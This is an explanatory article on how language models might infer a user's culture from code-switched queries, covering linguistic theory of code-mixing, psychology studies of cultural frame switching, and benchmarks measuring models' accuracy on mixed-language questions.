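# How language models read a user's culture from code-switched queries

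## What a code-switched query is, and what a model could infer from it

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. Some mixtures have everyday names, such as Hinglish (Hindi and English), Spanglish (Spanish and English) and Taglish (Tagalog and English). Some linguists use "code-switching" only for a change of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for a change within one. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) repeats that distinction but notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (Sitaram, Chandu and colleagues, 2019) treats them as synonyms.

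About 43% of the world's population is bilingual and a further 13% trilingual, according to Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*. These people mix languages in only some of what they write. Sitaram and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.5% of tweets are mixed. Some bilinguals do not mix languages at all. In *A Survey of Code-switching*, Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues (2023) describe a community of Konkani speakers in southern India who are also fluent in Kannada but do not mix the two.

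People also mix languages when they write to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The answer has to be in some language and style, and if the subject is family, food, money or law, it also has to rest on somebody's idea of what is normal. A cultural frame is the set of norms, references and defaults that a reader assumes when interpreting and answering a request. Saying that a model "decides" on a language or a frame is shorthand, because the model produces its answer piece by piece and may not select a culture in a separate step.

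### What counts as mixing

In *I am borrowing ya mixing?*, Bali, Sharma and colleagues (2014) studied about 7,000 posts and comments from four Indian Facebook pages, belonging to two film stars, a politician and the BBC's Hindi service. Their example of switching between sentences is "I was going for a movie yesterday. raaste men mujhe Sudha mil gayi". The Hindi sentence means "I met Sudha on the way". The same news with switches inside the sentence is "Main kal movie dekhne jaa rahi thi and raaste me I met Sudha".

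A sentence can contain a foreign word without being mixed, because languages borrow words. English borrowed "yoga" from India, and people use it without knowing any Indian language. Patro, Samanta and colleagues (2017), in *All that is English may be Hindi*, give a test for borrowing: people who speak only one language use its borrowed words, but only someone proficient in both languages can mix them. By that test "film" is now a Hindi word, since Hindi speakers who know no English use it all the time. When Patro and colleagues showed annotators mostly Hindi tweets containing the English words that their measure ranked as most likely to be borrowed, the annotators preferred the label "Hindi" in 88% of cases.

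Bali and colleagues found some words that were clearly borrowed, some that were clearly mixed in, and a large group in between that the evidence does not settle. Spelling sometimes helps, because a writer who types "gol" for "goal" or "bam" for "bomb" may not think of the word as English. Names can also mislead. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) points out that "Tendulkar scored more centuries than Kohli in Delhi" is entirely English, even though its topic is Indian.

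Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but people often type it in Latin letters. For example, "kaise ho" ("how are you") is romanised Hindi and contains no English. Only 206 posts on the Facebook pages were in Devanagari, yet in the sample that Bali and colleagues annotated closely, 398 sentences were Hindi and 698 were English, so most of the Hindi must have been in Latin letters. A program that took Latin letters as a sign of English would therefore mistake a great deal of ordinary Hindi for English.

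### Which language supplies the grammar

Consider a query constructed for illustration:

> Mummy papa ko kaise bataun ki main apne boyfriend ke saath move in kar rahi hoon?

It means "How do I tell my parents that I am moving in with my boyfriend?" The words come from both languages, but the grammar is Hindi throughout. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar of a mixed sentence the matrix language, and the language that supplies the inserted words or phrases the embedded language. Myers-Scotton (2005), in *Uniform structure*, gives two tests for the matrix language. It sets the order of the elements, and it supplies the endings and particles that tie the clause together, such as those that mark agreement between subject and verb. The embedded language contributes mainly nouns, verbs and self-contained phrases. In one of her examples, the English verb "treat" appears in a Xhosa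 sentence with Xhosa prefixes and suffixes.

The constructed query passes both tests for Hindi. *Ko* ("to") and *ke saath* ("with") follow their nouns, as Hindi requires, whereas English puts them before. The Hindi *kar rahi hoon*, from *karna* ("to do"), marks the tense and agreement, while "move in" adds only its meaning. This is a standard pattern. Whenever Bali and colleagues found a single English verb in a Hindi sentence, it came with a form of *karna*, as in "admit karna".

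Now a version with English grammar, also constructed:

> Yaar, how do I tell my gharwale that I am moving in with my boyfriend?

*Yaar* means roughly "mate", and *gharwale* are the people at home. English is now the matrix language and Hindi the embedded one. Mixing in this direction was rarer on the Facebook pages, where 7.2% of sentences with English grammar contained some Hindi, while 23.7% of those with Hindi grammar contained some English. The Hindi words inside English sentences were almost all nouns, often terms for relatives.

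The two versions carry slightly different information. *Rahi* is a feminine form, so the Hindi-grammar query marks its writer as a woman. The English-grammar query could also come from a man, for whom telling the family about a boyfriend may be a different conversation. *Gharwale* can also include more people than "parents". Anyone comparing a model's answers to two such prompts has to account for these differences before attributing a change in the advice to the language mixing.

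The matrix language is a contested idea. It is defined for one clause at a time, so it can't identify a single main language for a sentence whose first clause is English and whose second is Afrikaans, an example in Doğruöz and colleagues. They also report that different methods of finding the matrix language agree reliably only on sentences with simple insertions. Both constructed queries are of this kind, for which a plain word count usually gives the same answer as the grammar. Sitaram and colleagues mention word counts as a workable approximation.

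### How much mixing: the Code-Mixing Index

Researchers often want a number for how mixed a text is. The usual one is the Code-Mixing Index, which Srivastava and Singh set out as follows:

CMI = 100 × [1 − max(wᵢ) / (n − u)]

Here n is the number of tokens (treated as words), u is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names and hashtags, and max(wᵢ) is the number of words in the most common language. If every token is language-neutral, the index is 0 by definition. Otherwise it is the percentage of words outside the most common language.

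The Hindi-grammar query has 16 words and no names. If "boyfriend", "move" and "in" count as English and the other 13 words as Hindi, the index is 100 × (1 − 13/16) = 18.75. This treats *mummy* and *papa* as Hindi, which is how many Hindi speakers use them. An annotator who labels them English leaves 11 Hindi words, which raises the index to 31.25. An annotator who labels them Hindi and also counts "boyfriend" as Hindi gets 12.5. The highest of these values for the same sentence is two and a half times the lowest.

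The English-grammar query has 15 words, 13 of them English, and scores 13.3. The two queries therefore have similar scores despite their opposite grammars, and whether the Hindi-grammar one counts as more mixed depends on how "boyfriend" is labelled. The index measures only the amount of mixing. It ignores word order and which language supplies the grammar, so shuffling a sentence doesn't change its score.

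Papers also compute the index differently. A later version adds a weighted term for switch points, where the language changes from one word to the next; the Hindi-grammar query has four. *Harnessing Code Switching to Transcend the Linguistic Barrier* (2020) puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1, where two languages in equal parts give the maximum of 0.5, and sets the threshold for significant mixing in a document at 0.4. Both constructed queries would score well below that threshold. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires knowing the formula and labelling rules behind each one.

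### Four decisions in one answer

Answering the boyfriend query involves at least four decisions, which are easy to treat as one because a human adviser from the writer's own circle would make them all at once.

Output language is the main language of the answer, here Hindi or English. Register is the answer's style, including how much it mixes languages, which script it uses, and how formal it is. An answer in Devanagari that uses *mata-pita* for "parents" and one in Latin letters that uses *mummy papa* are both in Hindi, but the first would sound to many readers as formal as a government leaflet.

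References are the things in the world that the answer assumes as background. A suggestion to raise the subject over dinner implies some kind of food, and a mention of the lease or the legal position of unmarried couples implies some country's law. The answer may suggest a counsellor or an aunt as go-between, and it may assume that the parents live alone in another city or in a household with grandparents.

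Norms concern what the writer owes to whom. In this query, the main norm is how much parental approval matters. A model could treat the move as settled and help the writer announce it kindly, or it could treat her parents' agreement as part of what she needs and advise her to persuade them before she signs anything. The wording doesn't make clear which she wants. *Kaise bataun* ("how do I tell them") suggests an announcement, but people also ask how to say something when they are still hoping for permission.

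Suppose the writer lives in Delhi, wants a reply in the same mix of languages she used, and will not move without her parents' blessing. Here is how well three invented answers would suit her.

| Constructed answer | Output language | Register | References | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Hindi in Devanagari; suggests that an aunt in Delhi speak to the parents first, and that the move wait for their agreement | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
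| Relaxed Hinglish in Latin letters; mentions Delhi landlords; tells her she is an adult and need only inform her parents | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Plain English; discusses a New Jersey lease; advises her to win her parents' agreement before moving | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The relaxed Hinglish answer is the most likely to mislead an evaluator. It sounds like a friend from the same city and would get full marks on a test of language or style, but its central advice does not suit the person who asked. Almost everything in the plain English answer is a poor fit, except the part she may care about most.

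An evaluator also has to check these decisions in different ways. They can check output language mostly by counting words, and references by comparing them with facts once the country is known. Norms have no comparable answer key, because another woman in Delhi might want exactly the announcement that the table marks as wrong. For norms, an evaluator has to ask the writer, survey people like her, or at least test whether the advice changes when only the language of the question does. A good result on output language is therefore no evidence about how well a model handles norms.

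### Why the mixture is a weak clue to the writer's culture

The Hindi-grammar query could equally come from a student in Delhi, a nurse in New Jersey who grew up speaking Hindi at home, or a learner who knows Hindi grammar but falls back on English for "move in". The English-grammar version requires even less Hindi, only two words.

How far the query should shift a guess about place depends on how much more often people in one place would write it:

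odds of Delhi over New Jersey, given the query = (chance that a Delhi writer phrases it so ÷ chance that a New Jersey writer does) × odds before reading it

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1, and the model can't use the mixture to infer which of the two places the writer is in. It has only the starting odds. Suppose there are nine such writers in Delhi for every one in New Jersey (an invented figure). A model that always assumes Delhi is then right nine times in ten, but wrong about every writer in New Jersey.

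It is hard to say whether the chances really are equal, because, as Doğruöz and colleagues note, hardly any systematic studies compare Hindi-English mixing in India with the same mixing in the United States or Britain. They report that among Bengali immigrants in Britain, the first generation puts English words into Bengali, while younger speakers talk mainly in English with occasional switches to Bengali. English grammar with a little Hindi might therefore point to somebody raised abroad, but it might also point to a younger speaker in India. Doğruöz and colleagues cite an analysis of seven Bollywood films made between 1982 and 2004, in which Hindi led in the early films and English in the later ones, especially for younger characters. If film scripts are any guide to speech, the same shift has been happening inside India, and the matrix language separates generations at least as well as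 it separates countries.

Setting matters too. Sitaram and colleagues observe that the Hinglish of casual conversation may differ from that of Bollywood films, and both from the Hinglish of Twitter, so a model trained mostly on one kind may misjudge the others. Even a correct guess about the user's city wouldn't establish their family's norms, since families in Delhi, like families elsewhere, disagree about boyfriends. Other details in a conversation can be far better clues than the language mixture. For example, a mention of rent in rupees would probably do more to distinguish Delhi from New Jersey than anything in the grammar.

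## What studies of bilingual people show about mixing and culture

Somebody who reads the boyfriend query might infer that the writer lives between two cultures because she mixes Hindi and English, and that her question should therefore be read through the norms of both. This inference is sound only if three things are true. Her mixing must reveal something about her beyond the way everybody around her talks. A language must bring its culture's habits of thought to mind, in a direction that a stranger could predict. Two languages together must bring a blend of those habits to mind. Linguists have mainly studied what a listener can learn from a switch between languages, and psychologists have mainly studied what a language or a picture brings to mind.

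### What a listener can learn from a switch

The linguist John Gumperz, in *Discourse Strategies* (1982), treated a switch as a contextualisation cue, a signal of how to take the words, much like a change in tone of voice. In an invented example, a friend says, "You should tell your parents. Bata do, yaar." The Hindi means "just tell them, mate", which adds almost no information, but the switch may turn the advice into a plea. Speakers also switch to quote somebody, to single out one listener in a group, or to repeat a point with more force. Gumperz called a minority's home language its "we code" and the language it uses for formal dealings with outsiders its "they code", though he warned that these associations do not predict what a speaker will do in a given conversation.

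On this account, a switch between languages is a clue to what the speaker means at that moment. It needn't reveal anything about the speaker's general outlook, and a listener can interpret it only by knowing how the speaker usually talks.

Myers-Scotton set out her markedness model in *Social Motivations for Codeswitching* (1993), drawing largely on conversations in East Africa. In the model, people associate each language with a set of rights and obligations between speaker and listener. The unmarked choice is the language everyone expects in that situation. A speaker who makes a marked choice uses another language to propose a different relationship. For example, a visitor to a government office who switches from Swahili to the official's home language may be asking him to behave like a fellow villager.

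In some groups, mixing languages is the expected choice. Myers-Scotton argued that individual switches then need no separate explanation, although the overall pattern shows that the speakers count themselves as members of both language groups. Li Wei and other conversation analysts have objected that her model relies on social calculations by speakers that nobody can observe in a transcript.

Gumperz would ask what switching to English for "move in" does in the Hindi-grammar query, where it might make an awkward subject a little less awkward. Myers-Scotton would ask whether the writer's friends would have used the same words, which a reader who doesn't know her can't tell from a single message. If they would, the English is no sign that she partly belongs to another culture.

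Some switches have more mundane causes. Sitaram and colleagues describe research on trigger words, such as names and words that are similar in both languages, which tend to come just before a switch. They also cite evidence that bilinguals in conversation converge on similar rates of mixing, so how much someone mixes depends partly on the other speaker. English-German tweets usually contained only one switch, which suggested that their writers were giving the same content in both languages. Mixing of this kind serves two audiences, and the writer may not have a mixed outlook.

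### Taglish as the ordinary choice

The Philippines is a good place to see what mixing means when almost everyone does it. The national language is Filipino, a name that *BATAYAN* (Montalan, Layacan et al., 2025) uses interchangeably with Tagalog. The paper cites Go and Gustilo (2013), who argue that the country's real lingua franca is Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. This is a scholarly judgement and not a count of speakers, but if it is right, Taglish is the unmarked, or default, choice in many conversations.

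People may also mix languages for convenience, an explanation that Montalan and colleagues take from earlier work by Bautista. When they adapted English texts into Filipino, they found that an existing Tagalog translation had rendered the "rule of thirds", a guideline for composing photographs, literally as *tuntunin ng mga sangkatlo*. The phrase made no sense to the native speakers on the team, so they kept the English. A photographer in Manila who says "rule of thirds" in the middle of a Tagalog sentence reveals that she knows about photography, but very little about how she sees her obligations to her parents.

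Mixing can extend into the grammar of a single word without becoming more meaningful. *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts* (Yong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of *pagda-drive*, "driving", in which an English verb takes a Tagalog prefix. For someone who hears such words every day, this may be just the ordinary word for driving, even though it looks to an outsider like a striking fusion of two cultures.

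The unmixed message may even be the one that stands out. According to Montalan and colleagues, Tagalog sentences that begin with the subject followed by the particle *ay* are common in formal settings and can sound unnatural elsewhere, though linguists disagree about how unusual this word order is. A friend who suddenly wrote in careful, formal Tagalog might well be joking or annoyed.

A reader in Norway can still infer from Taglish that the writer is probably Filipino, but a neighbour in Manila already knew that. The neighbour may notice finer differences because, as Yong and colleagues point out, mixing varies with race, gender, class and place. When they asked native speakers to judge how natural mixed sentences were, they included one rating for sentences the speaker might say and another for sentences the speaker could imagine only from someone of another region or culture. So the details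 of how someone mixes languages can help a person who knows the community place them more precisely than the fact of mixing alone.

### Pictures and cultural frames

Even if bilingual people mixed languages deliberately, the mixing would matter for culture only if languages bring cultural frames to mind. Psychologists have tested a closely related idea called cultural frame switching, in which a cue prompts a person who has absorbed two cultures to shift from one culture's way of interpreting events to the other's.

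In the best-known experiment, Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000) showed students in Hong Kong pictures representing either Chinese or Western culture, then asked them to explain why a fish was swimming apart from a group. An explanation could be internal, placing the cause in the fish (it is leading the others), or external, placing it in the situation (the others are chasing it). Earlier research had found that people in China tend to explain such scenes externally and Americans internally. The Hong Kong students gave more external explanations after seeing the Chinese pictures than after seeing the Western ones.

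That study had only 75 participants. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, repeated it closely, though not exactly, with 107 students in Hong Kong. Each student saw eight pictures of American icons such as Abraham Lincoln, Chinese icons such as Confucius, or landscapes, and then rated explanations of the fish from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the ratings so that higher numbers meant more internal explanations. They then ran the test with 272 students in mainland China.

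| Average score | After American pictures | After landscapes | After Chinese pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong students | 3.24 | 3.07 | 2.70 |
| Mainland students | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.96 |

In Hong Kong, the gap between the American and Chinese groups was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. That was about half a point on the scale, and all the averages stayed fairly near the middle. The pictures shifted people's explanations but did not replace one way of thinking with another. In both samples, the Chinese pictures moved the average about twice as far from the landscape group's as the American pictures did. In Hong Kong, the difference between the American and landscape groups was not statistically significant.

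Wang and colleagues also tested 258 adults born before China began opening its economy in 1978, and found no effect. They had predicted this, reasoning that a picture of Lincoln can bring American habits of thought to mind only in someone who has absorbed some. The result makes it less likely that a visual feature of the pictures, such as how busy they look, shifts everybody's thinking. But the older group was also less educated than the mainland students (about 60% had at least an undergraduate degree, compared with 97%), so education could also explain the difference between the groups.

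Other features of the study also call for caution. The researchers did not register their design and analysis in advance. They asked the students who saw cultural icons which country each picture stood for, so some may have guessed what the study was about. A second measure also did not come out as expected. Earlier studies had found that people in East Asia are more likely than Westerners to see themselves as changeable and contradictory, so Chinese pictures should have strengthened that view, but students scored highest on it after seeing the American pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that American icons remind Chinese students of their conflicting identities. They may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

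Only 8.5% of the mainland students had studied abroad. If the effect is real, a person can pick up a second cultural frame from films, schooling and brands without leaving home. The writer of the boyfriend query may therefore be able to look at her situation in an American way even if she has never left Delhi.

### When people react against the cue

The picture experiments compare averages, which can hide people who react in opposite ways. *Negotiating Biculturalism* (Benet-Martínez, Leu and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of Chinese Americans. Those who saw their Chinese and American identities as compatible gave more external explanations after Chinese cues and more internal ones after American cues. Those who saw the two identities as opposed did the reverse.

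Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a share *p* of people shift towards a cue by an amount *s*, and everyone else shifts away from it by the same amount. The average shift is then

*ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = (2*p* − 1)*s*

If 70% of people move by *s* in the direction of the cue and the other 30% move by *s* in the opposite direction, the average shift is only 0.4*s*. If the split is even, the average is zero, and an experimenter who looked only at averages would conclude that the cue had no effect.

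Using Hindi in a message might bring Indian family norms to mind for one writer and make another want to resist them, even if their messages are identical. To tell the difference, a reader would have to know how the writer feels about her two cultures, which a short question tends to leave out.

### The same person in two languages

Studies that use language as the cue are closer to a choice of words than studies that use pictures of Confucius. In *Do bilinguals have two personalities?*, Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006) first documented differences between monolingual people in the United States and Mexico. They then gave three samples of Spanish-English bilinguals a standard personality questionnaire in both languages. Scientific American put the number of bilinguals at 225, from both countries.

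Spanish-English bilinguals described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish. Americans had scored higher than Mexicans on those three traits, so the bilinguals' answers shifted towards those of the people whose language they were using. According to The Psychologist, the researchers checked that the questionnaire's translation did not cause the effect. Ramírez-Esparza, one of the researchers, called the changes modest.

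The lower agreeableness scores in Spanish are surprising because Mexican culture has an ideal of warmth and politeness, *simpatía*, which one would expect Spanish to bring out. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues proposed that Spanish did bring it out, but that *simpatía* includes modesty, and modest people do not claim to be especially agreeable. Another possibility is that people who answer in Spanish compare themselves with other Spanish speakers and so hold themselves to a higher standard. Under either explanation, the language affected how people presented themselves but may not have changed their behaviour.

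A later study, *Hablo Inglés y Español* (2017), used written self-descriptions instead of questionnaires. 193 Mexican-American bilinguals spent 15 minutes describing their personality in one language, then did the same in the other about a week later, with the order varied between people. The researchers used software to find words that tended to occur together and interpreted the clusters as themes. They concluded that themes from American culture were more prominent in English and themes from Mexican culture in Spanish. One student wrote in English about her love of learning and her grades, and in Spanish about being a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend. The researchers used judgement to name the clusters and had expectations about what they would find, but a major strength of the design is that it compares people with themselves.

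In three studies quoted in *Language and personality*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, language triggered a switch of frame only in people who were bicultural as well as bilingual. Someone who learned Spanish at school may speak it well without thinking any differently in it. The post also describes a shift that contradicted a popular stereotype, in which Spanish would lead bicultural women to see themselves as dependent on others and English would lead them to see themselves as self-sufficient. That result is hard to reconcile with the faithful daughter of *Hablo Inglés y Español*. Both results could be right, since the tasks and samples differed, but then a listener could not work out the direction of the shift from general knowledge of the two cultures.

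Even if a model guessed the user's cultural frame perfectly, it still wouldn't know what kind of reply the user wanted. A student who thinks of herself as a daughter when she writes in Spanish might, for that reason, want a friend to remind her that she is also an adult with plans of her own.

### Two cultures at once

All these experimenters cued people with pictures of one culture or with one language at a time. A mixed sentence contains two languages, and its effect is not necessarily halfway between theirs. Bender and Adams (2021), in *Priming Culture(s)*, mention "bicultural priming", in which experimenters cue both cultures together, as one of the methods inspired by research on multicultural people.

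In *Multiculturalism and Creativity*, Saad, Damian and colleagues (2012) showed pictures to 177 Chinese American students in California. Some saw the Statue of Liberty and Mount Rushmore, some the Great Wall and a Chinese opera singer, and some the Great Wall and the Statue of Liberty. The students wrote about the culture or cultures in the pictures and later listed as many uses for a paperclip as they could. Before the experiment, they had rated statements such as "I feel that I am a cultural blend".

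Students who felt more blended had more original ideas, but only if they had seen pictures of both cultures. The relationship between blending and originality was 0.34 in that group, compared with −0.21 after only the Chinese pictures and −0.11 after only the American ones, and neither negative figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. If seeing both sets averaged the effects of seeing each one, the figure should have fallen between the two negative ones. Saad and colleagues traced the effect to the number of ideas, because the more blended students who had seen both sets came up with more uses for the paperclip.

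Of these experiments, this one is the closest to testing a mixed-language cue, but it still differs from one. The students saw pictures, and the paperclip task has little to do with how much a parent's approval matters. A picture of the Great Wall beside the Statue of Liberty also draws attention to two cultures, which *pagda-drive* may not do for someone who says it every day.

### A mixed identity as an identity of its own

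The idea of a mixed frame usually assumes that a bicultural person has two complete sets of norms and falls somewhere between them. *More Than the Sum of Its Parts* sets out a rival theory that negotiating two cultures can produce ways of thinking that come from neither. In *The role of early immersive culture mixing in cultural identifications of multiculturals*, Martin, Shao and Thomas apply a similar idea to people who grew up with a mixture of cultures at home. These people may identify with their household's hybrid culture as well as with the cultures that went into it.

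The woman in the boyfriend query might belong to a circle with its own custom. In an invented example, a daughter tells her brother about the move first and her parents once she has signed the lease, and everyone avoids mentioning it to the grandparents. Nobody could calculate that custom from Indian and American norms, because it isn't a midpoint between them. An averaged frame would place her near the middle of a scale from "her parents' approval is irrelevant" to "she can't move without it".

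Some experimental evidence supports the rival view. Wang and colleagues report a study by Martin and Shao (2016) that compared people raised in mixed households, or taken abroad at a young age, with people who came to a second culture later. The later group gave more external explanations after Chinese cues than after Australian ones. For those who grew up with both cultures, explanations did not differ between cues. Martin and Shao concluded that these people interpret everything through a single hybrid frame rather than switching between two.

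The conclusion is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the result. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to mixed households, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The average would also stay unchanged if some people followed the cue and others reacted against it, as in the studies by Benet-Martínez and colleagues. Wang and colleagues point out that students in Hong Kong, who encounter Western culture from an early age, do respond to the pictures. The two results could be compatible if many of these students encounter Western culture mainly at school and Chinese culture mainly at home, which would give them two separate frames despite the early start.

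Identifying strongly with two cultures is a poor guide to whether a person feels they have blended them. Saad and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong identification with both cultures correlated only 0.10 with feeling blended, so the two measures shared just 1% of their variation. Even if a reader could infer from a mixed message that the writer identifies with both cultures, which is doubtful, the reader would learn almost nothing about whether she blends them or keeps them apart.

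A better test would add a third session to the design of *Hablo Inglés y Español*, where people answer questions in the mix of languages they use with friends. If mixing brings up an average of two cultural frames, the mixed-language answers should fall between the answers in each language. Answers outside that range, or themes absent from both single-language sessions, would suggest that mixing brings up a separate identity. People who have only one frame should answer much the same way in all three sessions.

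## Benchmarks of whether models understand code-switched requests

Before blaming an odd answer on the wrong cultural frame, an evaluator needs to know whether the model understood the question. Suppose a model answers the boyfriend query with advice on persuading the writer's parents to let her boyfriend move into the family home. The model may have assumed an Indian household in which adult children live with their parents, or it may have misread the Hindi and confused who is moving where. If it misread the Hindi, the answer is not evidence of what it assumes about Indian families.

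Researchers usually test understanding with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They mix another language into the questions of an English benchmark and count how many more the model gets wrong.

### Foreign nouns in English, and English nouns elsewhere

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made code-switched versions of three benchmarks. Belebele asks questions about a short passage, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and XNLI gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers combined English with Arabic, German, French and Chinese, so their results apply to Hinglish, Spanglish and Taglish only by analogy.

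Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the mixing in two steps. It rewrote each sentence with blanks in place of some nouns, then filled the blanks with nouns from a translation of the same sentence, keeping the grammar of the matrix language. The researchers tested eight models, all from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 in sizes 3B, 7B and 72B, Mistral 7B, and ALLaM 7B, which specialises in Arabic. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

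Every model did worse when English sentences contained foreign nouns. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70% correct to 66% or 67%, depending on the language, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 59% to between 48% and 52%. Putting English nouns into sentences in other languages helped or made no difference in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B in Chinese, which lost one point.

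The asymmetry looks less strange when the scores for both directions stand side by side, as they do here for Arabic.

| Model | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns | English with Arabic nouns | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 48% | 47% | 57% |
| ALLaM 7B | 51% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 66% | 65% | 69% |

The scores for mixed text all fall between those for plain Arabic and plain English. This is most likely because these models are better at English than Arabic, so English words make an Arabic text easier and Arabic words make an English text harder. If the same holds for Hindi, "move in" may be one of the easier parts of the boyfriend query for a model to understand.

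Mixing languages seems to lower scores slightly in itself, beyond the effect of familiarity with English. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 68% in plain French and 69% in plain English, but only 65% on English with French nouns.

Mohamed and colleagues also replaced about 20% of the words at random, ignoring grammar. They expected this to lower scores more than the grammatical noun swaps, but the drop was about the same, and the two largest models scored slightly higher on the random version. This doesn't prove that grammar makes no difference to models' performance, because the two versions also differ in which words they replace. A question's meaning often depends on its nouns, whereas random replacement also affects words like "the" and "of".

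Telling the models that the text was mixed had inconsistent effects. It raised Qwen 2.5 72B to between 70% and 72%, above its score for plain English, although the plain English questions came without such an instruction. The same kind of warning cut Llama 3.1 70B from 67% to 50% on English with Chinese nouns. Further training had steadier effects. Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost up to 11 points, recovered three or four after training on about 14,600 mixed examples made from TED talks. The conference version of the paper (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports the same asymmetry and the same contrast between prompting and training.

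### Factual questions in sixteen mixtures

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues released the CodeMixQA benchmark in January 2026 with their paper *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*. It includes Hindi and Spanish but not Tagalog. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, an English benchmark, and had GPT-5.2 mix each one with 12 other languages in turn. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear both in their own scripts and in Latin letters, which brings the number of variants to 16.

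GPT-5.2 wrote four versions of every question in every variant. In one, it swapped words and phrases at random, up to half of the text. The other three had to sound natural, and two of those also had to keep the grammar of one language, English in one version and the second language in the other.

One question asks for the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. A model can understand the question and still not know the date, so even the English scores are low. The table gives each model's F1 score out of 100 for the original English questions and its average for all the mixed ones.

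| Model | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 20.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Winata and colleagues report that models lost about 11% of their original score on average. GPT-4.1 lost 8% of its score, or 3.3 points, while GPT-OSS 20B lost about a quarter. The models that lost almost nothing had answered so few questions correctly in English that their scores could not fall much further.

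Winata and colleagues compare mixed questions with English ones, but not with the same questions in plain Hindi or plain Spanish, whereas the earlier table includes a column for plain Arabic. A lower score could therefore come from the mixing or from the presence of another language. The Japanese results suggest that the amount of English matters a great deal. GPT-OSS 120B scored 28.5 on Japanese-English questions with English grammar, about the same as on the English originals, but only 17.9 on those with Japanese grammar.

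GPT-4.1 scored 37.9 on the Spanish mixtures and about 37.4 on the Hindi ones, in both Devanagari and Latin letters. Script affected smaller models more, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-OSS 20B did better on Hindi in Devanagari (17.8 against 14.6), while Gemma 3 12B did better on Bengali in Latin letters (9.7 against 7.4). One small model's result on the boyfriend query, which is in Latin letters, would therefore be a poor guide to another's.

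Winata and colleagues found that the models that write out their reasoning before answering consistently did so in English, even when most of the question was in another language. Reasoning in English may be harmless when the question asks for a date of birth, but these questions don't test whether it would affect advice about parents.

### Would anybody write it like that?

Native speakers rated all versions of a sample of 100 CodeMixQA questions from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for faithfulness to the original. Questions with the second language's grammar averaged 3.88 for naturalness, and those with English grammar averaged 2.99. The models did slightly better on the less natural questions, averaging 14.9 against 14.4, so a benchmark made of unnatural questions with English grammar could slightly overstate a model's ability.

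The Spanish ratings fit the idea of a matrix language. Questions sounded natural when one language supplied the grammar of the whole clause, even with words from the other, but wrong when the two grammars conflicted, as in "In which año did". In the Korean questions, raters noticed dates in the English order of day, month and year, although Korean puts the year first. They also disliked switches in the middle of a fixed expression, such as "recreational mathematics" with only the second word in Korean.

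Nine of the 12 languages had only one rater each, so a difference in ratings between languages may just be a difference between two people. Raters may also have rated questions highly that contained hardly any mixing. Two of Winata and colleagues' examples of natural-sounding questions contain no English words. One, "Cuánto dinero, en euros, se ordenó al cirujano?", is plain Spanish, and the other is an ordinary Japanese sentence that spells foreign names in the Japanese script for foreign words.

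A mixing score is no substitute for such ratings. Winata and colleagues use a version of the Code-Mixing Index that adds the number of switch points:

CMI = (number of words − words in the most common language + switch points) / number of words

The Hindi-grammar boyfriend query scores (16 − 13 + 4)/16, or about 0.44, compared with 0.19 when its switch points are not counted. Neither figure measures whether a Hindi speaker would write the sentence. In CodeMixQA, raters found the Spanish questions more natural with Spanish grammar than with English grammar, although the index was lower (0.48 against 0.73). They also found the Hindi questions more natural with Hindi grammar, but there the index was higher (0.54 against 0.35).

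The Hindi rater's comments also show that a good sentence can be unrealistic. The Devanagari versions received slightly higher marks for naturalness, yet people mostly use Latin letters when they mix Hindi and English informally. Many of the mixed questions were also more polished than the English originals, and someone typing to a chatbot on a phone is unlikely to be that careful.

### What artificial mixing leaves out

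These tests have a more basic limitation that better ratings would not fix. In *Lost in the Mix* and CodeMixQA, a model inserted the switches into finished English text, so they carry no information about a writer's mood, relationships or background. In a real message, the writer chose to switch, perhaps to soften a request or to quote her mother. The tests can show whether a model recovers the literal content of a mixed sentence, but not whether it notices what a person meant by switching.

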